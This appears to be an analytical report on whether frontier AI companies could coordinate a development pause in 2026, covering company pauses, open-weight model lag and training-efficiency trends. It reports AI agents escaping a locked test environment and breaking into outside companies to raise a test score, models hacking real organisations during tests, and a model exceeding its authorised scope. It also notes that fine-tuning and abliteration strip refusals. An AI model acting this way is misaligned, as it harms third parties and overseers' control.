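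Anthropic has adopted a small measure against this problem. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Under that rule, no company could immediately use a new model to extend its lead, so the others would have more time to respond.

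### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Washington time on Saturday 12 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Endorsements this quick are what we would expect if fewer actors can reach an understanding faster.

Amodei argued that slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026, he thought, models were worth studying, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He said his views had changed because AI was advancing much faster, having begun to help build its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared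 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others watch Anthropic but doesn't slow it down, and that any slowdown depends on somebody else.

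The executives committed to very little in their replies. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and said in a separate post that he had been warning about AI for a long time. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details still needed work. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). He had already told his staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown and pointed instead to Meta's own delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

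Altman also promised to admit evaluators. This was the only part of the exchange that could have changed the repeated game, because evaluators could have shortened the time before a defection was detected.

David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that a refusal would show everyone that they wanted rules to protect them from smaller competitors. But a refusal would prove less than he suggested, because a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown might also refuse to go first, for the same reasons as in the repeated game.

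A more basic doubt is whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma at all, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says they do. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the companies would be better off holding back together but each is tempted to race, so each must prefer a joint pause to an open race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his follow-up of 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wants it to go more slowly.

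In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Dario Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all relevant parties took part. If he would, better monitoring and a small group of companies might be enough to get him to join. Otherwise, these conditions could help slow development but would never produce a pause.

Companies may also disagree about who their restraint would harm. In the LessWrong discussion *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter imagines a company that gives AI an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. By those estimates, stopping alone would be a mistake even on purely moral grounds. The figures are illustrative, but every company could reason this way, and they can't all be the safest. If they did reason this way, their shared fear of the technology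 would make them race harder.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies stopped some of their work in 2026. The table lists the main interruptions between August and November. Pretraining is the main stage of training, and reinforcement learning is a later stage that rewards the model for good answers.

| Company and start | What it held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Security after its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks, and somewhat longer for the largest run |
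| Anthropic, August | Some of its riskier training environments | Alignment and security work | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date announced in September |
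| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks |

The first of these followed the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the details, including the restart of the largest run on 28 August.

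The August measures Anthropic described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) are the closest thing to one company following another. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure therefore seems to have led a rival to look for the same fault. But Anthropic had problems of its own to fix, so its measures do not show that it would have slowed down merely because OpenAI had.

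The September pause is a better test, because Anthropic had by then publicly called for a slower pace. OpenAI stopped training frontier models on about 20 September. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, then repaired the flaws the agents found. Two days into the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release doesn't show that Anthropic was training models during the pause, since it had presumably finished training that one earlier. But no frontier company announced that it would wait for OpenAI.

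A rival that did want to wait would have struggled to know when to stop. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that relied only on OpenAI's public statements could have stayed idle for three weeks after OpenAI restarted. OpenAI later complained of a similar uncertainty, saying it had paused "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

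Less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of the decision. Holding back a release limits what outsiders can do with a model, but the company can still use it internally, so this was the weakest restraint in the table on advancing the frontier.

Anthropic's November delay was the most surprising case for the theory, because it was unilateral, nothing had gone wrong, and it affected the main stage of training. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. A commenter on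 StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's account. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so a Tech Trenches post accepts that Anthropic delayed something. But the post also notes that two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, and that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Investors did not react badly to the delay, though the rise may have had little to do with it, because an index was about to add the company, which forces some funds to buy.

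### Why companies paused alone but not together

The simplest version of the theory predicts that no company will stop alone, so these pauses need explaining. In most cases, the company paused to fix a problem that threatened the company itself. OpenAI would face lawsuits and angry customers if its agents kept breaking into other firms, and Anthropic would lose its most valuable property if somebody stole the parameters of its next model. Olson would have expected a member to act alone when it keeps most of the benefit. The pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself when its fixes were good enough to resume.

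A reputation for safety can reward a company by helping it recruit. Olson thought large groups needed rewards like this, which go only to contributors. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This reward probably works better for habits such as publishing safety research than for a long pause, since many of the best researchers want to work on the most advanced models. A company that tries to lead on safety while staying at the frontier also gives its rivals a reason to speed up, as thezvi objects.

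The larger sums involved in frontier AI make restraint harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments last for years, and the company has to pay whether or not it trains a new model. A six-week pause would barely affect its ability to pay, but a two-year pause might leave it unable to do so.

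Rodriguez reports that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This looks like the punishment stage of the repeated game, but without the agreement that is supposed to come first. One careless release could lead a second company to lower its standards, and then a third.

By 2 December 2026, no two frontier developers had publicly agreed to stop the same work at the same time. On 30 November Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all called for limits or common rules within hours of one another. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios column, reports that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. It quotes his conclusion that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The Berg letter,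 which began with a promise to stop, appeared three months after its authors first met. Three months is too short to rule out an AI pause, but the leaders' quick agreement in September had not made one noticeably easier.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about starting with a single company. They examined fifty older ways of controlling risky decisions and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They suggest that a laboratory first publish who has the power to stop a system, and how long it takes to build and to check one. This would require little of the laboratory and make later promises easier to monitor. However, a list of arrangements that survived probably leaves out those that one party tried and nobody copied. They also deliberately do not ask anyone to slow down in this first step.

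### The halt in mirror-life research

The halt in work on mirror-image organisms is the most recent case of a small research community giving up a line of research. Mint reports that Kate Adamala, who led the December 2024 *Science* paper calling for the halt, had been one of four principal investigators on a major US government grant for research on mirror cells. The halt has held so far, and its supporters have since met in Manchester and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, with another meeting planned in Singapore.

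Matthan's list of reasons includes the size of the community, but no investors or governments had a stake, which removed much of the temptation to cheat. The *Science* paper put the creation of a mirror organism at least a decade away, so nobody gave up a result that was within reach. The scientists also agreed that nobody could contain the harm, so a laboratory that cheated and succeeded would have endangered its own staff. In the repeated game, *d* was probably lower than *r*. If so, there was no dilemma to overcome, and a much larger community might have stopped too.

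The 1974 moratorium is stronger evidence that restraint is easier with fewer actors, because those biologists could have done the suspended experiments the following week. But three years later, only a few groups were competing to clone the insulin gene, and one of them broke the rules, so having few competitors may not be enough when the potential reward is large.

Matthan also points out that a broad pause in AI would slow research in the other sciences that now use it, a problem the biologists did not face. But he thinks the mirror-life approach might suit narrow areas, such as AI that helps design organisms without human supervision. A company that promised to stay out of that area could keep selling its other products, so it would have much less reason to break its promise.

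## Open-weight models and how long a pause could keep a capability scarce

A promise by the leading companies does not cover models that other developers have published. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that it was about as capable as a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. If the leading companies paused, developers like Moonshot could keep working, and the paused capability would stay scarce only until one of them matched it and released the model's parameters.

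### What a download provides

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A single server with eight recent AI chips can hold that in memory, so a small company or a well-funded criminal group could rent enough hardware to run it. According to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, models small enough for private users to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

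The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples to change what it does well or is willing to do. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a little fine-tuning can undo this. Another technique, abliteration, finds the internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it. Some models hardly need either technique. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model never refused.

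Anyone who has a model's parameters can generate as much text as their hardware allows and train other models on that text. They can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which paid services mostly hide. Another model can learn more from these probabilities than from the text alone.

But downloading a model is not enough to train a successor at the frontier. The download rarely includes the training data or the practice tasks used later in training. Starting from published parameters avoids most of the cost of the main training stage, but improving on them still requires a computing cluster. Most of a developer's computing budget goes on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the combined total for MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open-weight models.

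In 1974, by contrast, having the material was enough to do the restricted work. A laboratory that received pSC101 and some EcoRI could do any experiment Cohen could, including those the Berg letter asked it to defer.

A company that keeps its model's parameters private can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the parameters, because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. If companies paused because they had found that existing models were dangerous, those with private models could withdraw them the same day, but Z.ai could not withdraw GLM-5.2, because its parameters are already public.

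### Measuring the lag

The lag between open-weight models and the closed ones that companies keep private can mean two things. It can be how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open one, or how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. Planning a pause requires the second figure, but researchers can only measure the first, because no open model has matched today's closed ones yet.

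*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, sets thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart. It measures the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold to when an open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later.

Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead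 in at least 5% of the recalculations. That test is generous, and the average lag rose to six months when the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's.

AISI measured the lag only on cyberattacks. Its July 2026 report covered two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in websites, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a model seven months older that wasn't the best even when it was released. The range of four to seven months therefore mainly describes GLM-5.2.

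AISI warns against drawing conclusions from these results about any capability other than cyber. It adds that the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
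| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

Raschka's estimate of the lag is the latest and the lowest. It was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and had grown to 93 by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Estimates made on the day of a release therefore look smaller than averages over time.

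The lag shows no clear trend. AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap on cyber. In the LessWrong analysis, the lag was shortest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended a line through the lag on one popular index, which put it at zero on 3 December. He didn't believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Raschka's measurement, taken on that day with a related index, still showed a lag of three months.

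### Reasons to think the followers are further behind

The LessWrong estimates of how far open models trail the frontier are almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. A developer can train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Developers of open models seem to do this more, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

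CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large the effect might be. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished CAISI test that involves rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78% respectively. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

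Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid the developer's own service and run open models through other hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. Hosting problems can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. But they may explain part of the LessWrong figure. OpenAI also had access to some questions in one of the private benchmarks, which may have made closed models look better than they were.

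Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Amodei had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks later, and took this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks, so Kimi K3 did not refute Amodei's estimate. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. It never ran code of its own choosing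 on the target, which the American models did in 20 of the tasks.

All of these estimates compare released models, but companies also have better ones that they have not released. Unreleased versions of Claude found the new attack on the mathematics behind some encryption standards that Anthropic announced in November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. The followers therefore lag behind the leaders' unreleased models by more than any figure in the table, though outsiders cannot measure how much more.

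A model can be well behind the frontier and still do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks, could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. Kimi K3's failures suggest that his claim was premature for the strongest abilities, but the Firefox result supports it for weaker ones that are still dangerous.

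### A seven-month pause

Suppose the leading AI companies stopped for seven months, as the biologists did, and released nothing new. If the followers were four months behind at the start, they would catch up three months before the pause ended. If the true lag is six months, they would catch up one month before the end. If it is eight to ten months, the pause would end before they caught up.

This assumes that followers keep improving as fast as before. If they start *L* months behind and move at a fraction *s* of the leaders' earlier speed, they need *L* / *s* months to catch up. They catch up during a pause of *P* months if

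*s* > *L* / *P*

If followers are four months behind when a seven-month pause begins, they could work two-fifths slower and still catch up before it ends, because they need only 4/7, or about 57%, of their usual speed.

| Lag at the start | Months to match at full speed | At three-quarters speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 months | 9 | 12 | 18 |

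If followers do keep their speed, a pause does not change how long an existing capability stays scarce. With a four-month lag, an open model would match today's best closed model in four months whether or not the leaders stopped. But by stopping for those four months, the leaders would lose the four-month lead they would otherwise have kept, which gives them a reason not to agree to a pause longer than the lag. If Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks lasted no longer than that, it would have left some of the lead intact by every estimate in the table.

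The pause could still help defenders. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before similar models become available without safeguards. Normally, the leaders produce a stronger model before defenders have finished dealing with the last one, but during a pause defenders could spend the whole period on dangers they had already seen.

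The start of the period is less definite than the calculation suggests, because companies that stop training may still have finished models to release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the same month it announced its delay. If the leaders kept releasing such models for two months, followers would have a higher level to match but also better models to learn from.

### Learning from the leaders

Distillation is the main reason to doubt that followers would keep advancing as fast. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers (and the reasoning, if the service reveals it), and trains its own model to produce the same text. The weaker model learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error.

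Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. Narrow skills transfer to small models more easily than broad knowledge, which needs a bigger model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 97% for R1, but only 62% on difficult science questions, against 72%. Another, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in mathematics and 34% in science.

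Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less compute, though it stresses that the evidence is patchy. It doubts the saving is as much as tenfold, which is roughly what followers would need to make up for having less compute. A developer also still has to run its own reinforcement learning, since a model cannot learn to handle long tasks from copied answers alone.

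People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Several leading ones deny relying on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The investment firm Sequoia Capital credits them with excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and thinks distillation mainly shortens the expensive last step from a good model to one near the frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyberattacks than at other tasks. That would make sense if Claude and GPT refuse to answer many questions about cyberattacks, because a refusal gives the other developer nothing to copy.

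Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. These changes may show whether developers can lengthen the lag, which Tom's Hardware estimates could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips at the same time, so if the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

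Followers also copy methods. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this as a cycle in which one company makes a breakthrough and the others work out what it did and catch up.

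If the followers depend on the leaders in these ways, they would probably catch up to the paused level roughly on schedule and then slow down. Until they reached that level, they would still have stronger models to query and methods already shown to work, but beyond it they would have neither. That slowdown should reassure companies worried about falling behind during the last three months of a pause. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that a follower would overtake the leaders through a major discovery of its own while the leaders have so much more compute, but does not rule it out.

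A slowdown at that point would come too late to keep the paused capability scarce. To delay the followers before they reached that capability, the leaders would also have to limit access to their best models, for instance by selling them only to selected customers. OpenAI did something similar when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because outsiders could not distil a model they could not use. A company that restricted access to all its best models would lose far more revenue than one that only stopped training.

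### Whether the community is still small

One view is that open weights make the small number of leading companies irrelevant, because the people who download a model have not agreed to any pause. Existing oversight also covers open models poorly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk apply to certain closed frontier models but apparently not, so far, to open ones. If a pause is meant to prevent misuse of a capability, five companies can achieve that only until open models catch up.

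The opposite view is that downloading a model does not make anyone a frontier developer. Someone who fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro to write malware is dangerous but cannot advance the frontier, so an agreement not to advance it does not need to include them. This seems right for a pause of a few months. During a longer pause, developers who had caught up to the paused level would need only more chips or cheaper training to go further, so the agreement would have to include them.

 

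Few companies publish models near the frontier, so an agreement on publishing might not need many more members. Moonshot led Raschka's index in December. Amazon had the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the closed frontier, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* names Mistral as another recent publisher. Companies can also change whether they publish. Epoch AI recounts that Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after R1's success, while Meta, once the best-known champion of open release, moved towards closed models. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore depends partly on business decisions, and it would grow if the companies closest behind the frontier stopped publishing. But to keep a paused capability scarce, every company able to match it would have to withhold its model, because a single release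 would make the capability widely available.

Supporters of open release think that keeping a capability scarce is itself dangerous, because it gives a few companies power over everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in a 2024 essay, when Meta still published its main models. The argument is especially strong during a pause, when the leaders could go on using and selling models that nobody else had. A customer with a downloaded model doesn't have to send its data to one of these companies or worry that the company will change or withdraw the model. Researchers can study the inside of the model without asking permission, and AISI says that some of its safety work requires this.

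Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of Delangue quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The two are partly talking about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack and few hospitals do.

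Open weights are a limited check on concentrated power because running models takes hardware. Someone who downloads a model does not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for what that model can do, but still lacks their chips. A company that can run a hundred thousand copies of a model has a great advantage over one that can run ten, even if the parameters are identical.

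## Cheaper training and better algorithms

A small developer can download a capable model but lacks the chips to train a better one. However, training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, so a long pause would give more newcomers time to approach the frontier.

### Chips, algorithms and borrowed models

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to chips that do more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. They write the relationship as

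performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

where fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, and the gains multiply. From 2006 to 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy from AI chips doubled about every two years, which is 1.4 times a year. If better algorithms also cut the operations needed to a third each year, the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

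Cheaper chips and better algorithms have different effects on a pause that sets its limit in FLOP. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but such a run still exceeds a limit of 10²⁴. Better algorithms weaken the limit, because a permitted run produces a more capable model than the people who set the limit expected. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel while engineers keep improving the engine.

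"Better algorithms" usually includes better training data, and existing models are a good source of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and took 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Companies behind the leader can save compute this way more easily than the leader can, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

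### Why the estimates differ

In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. This became the standard figure, but it covers only the main stage of training and stops before developers began releasing reasoning models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined many benchmarks into one scale of capability and assumed that

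capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To measure k, they needed models that a developer had built to one recipe at several sizes. They had enough data for only three such families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

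e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He chose a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, and measured how fast the smallest amount of compute any model had used to reach each score fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold. Ho and colleagues had left out models they knew to be distilled, but Scher included them because developers who are catching up learn from whatever models exist. He calls the result catch-up progress, to distinguish it from how fast better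 algorithms alone would advance the frontier. Catch-up progress is the relevant quantity for predicting how many developers could reach a paused frontier.

Scher's method is also noisy. His estimates of how much the compute needed to reach a given score falls each year range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week apart with similar scores, and Claude took roughly a tenth of the compute, a gap too large to come from a week of better algorithms. A critic in the comments adds that training to the benchmarks and using extra compute at answer time both make later models look more efficient than they are. Yet Scher forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 20-fold in the next year, and the critic forecast a similar drop of about 13-fold.

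Epoch AI's review of all these studies puts the rate at tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author adds that this is a guess and might change from day to day.

### One capability, two years later

Suppose a capability needs a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and rent, the run would take 150,000 chips a little over three months and cost about $870 million. The table shows what the same capability would require after two years at three of the estimated rates.

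| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Chips for a run of the same length | Cost at today's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 | $96 million |
| 6-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4,200 | $24 million |
| 16-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 600 | $3.4 million |

If chips also keep doubling their operations per dollar every two years, the costs in the last column halve again. A newcomer still needs the backing of a large company or a government to pay the cost in the top row, but a well-funded university department could pay the cost in the bottom row.

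Meanwhile, if the compute in the leader's largest run grows fivefold a year, that run will reach about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP after two years, which would take 3.75 million of today's chips. The leader also benefits from better algorithms. Even if they become only three times as efficient each year, that run would achieve as much as a run of 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP would today.

As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer also gets more capability for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Large spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first and lose exclusive use of it later, by which time they have usually developed more advanced ones. Their lead shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s,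 and larger budgets have brought almost no improvement since. Some dangerous capabilities may not require a big budget at all. AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help people design biological weapons.

A pause would interrupt the performance effect but not the access effect. The leaders would stop turning new efficiency into more capable models, while everyone else could keep using it to approach the level where the leaders stopped. A developer with a fixed amount of compute, equal to 1/*r* of the leaders' last run, would match that run after

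log(*r*) / log(*a*) years

where *a* is the yearly fall in the compute needed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | With a tenth of the leaders' compute | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |

Over a seven-month pause, these rates would cut the compute needed by factors of about 1.9, 2.8 and 5. With better algorithms alone, a developer could therefore train a frontier model only if it already had at least a fifth to a half of the leaders' compute, and few do. Over two or three years, dozens of developers could become able to train one. Developers that also buy more chips each year would reach that point sooner, which helps explain why the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months.

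During a pause, the leaders could also keep improving their algorithms through small experiments and keep adding chips. Their first training run afterwards might then be a much bigger jump than any they had given up. An agreement would need to limit the size of that run, or the pause would only postpone their progress.

### Whether newcomers gain as much as leaders

The calculation assumes that an improvement helps every developer equally. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and know-how in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance in the best models, but know-how mattered much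 more in weaker ones. The least compute that any major developer needed to score 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold within 26 months, or at least sixfold a year.

These figures show both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. However, the data end when reasoning models were still new, and Epoch AI points to a later year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Compute may therefore explain less of frontier capabilities now than it did then.

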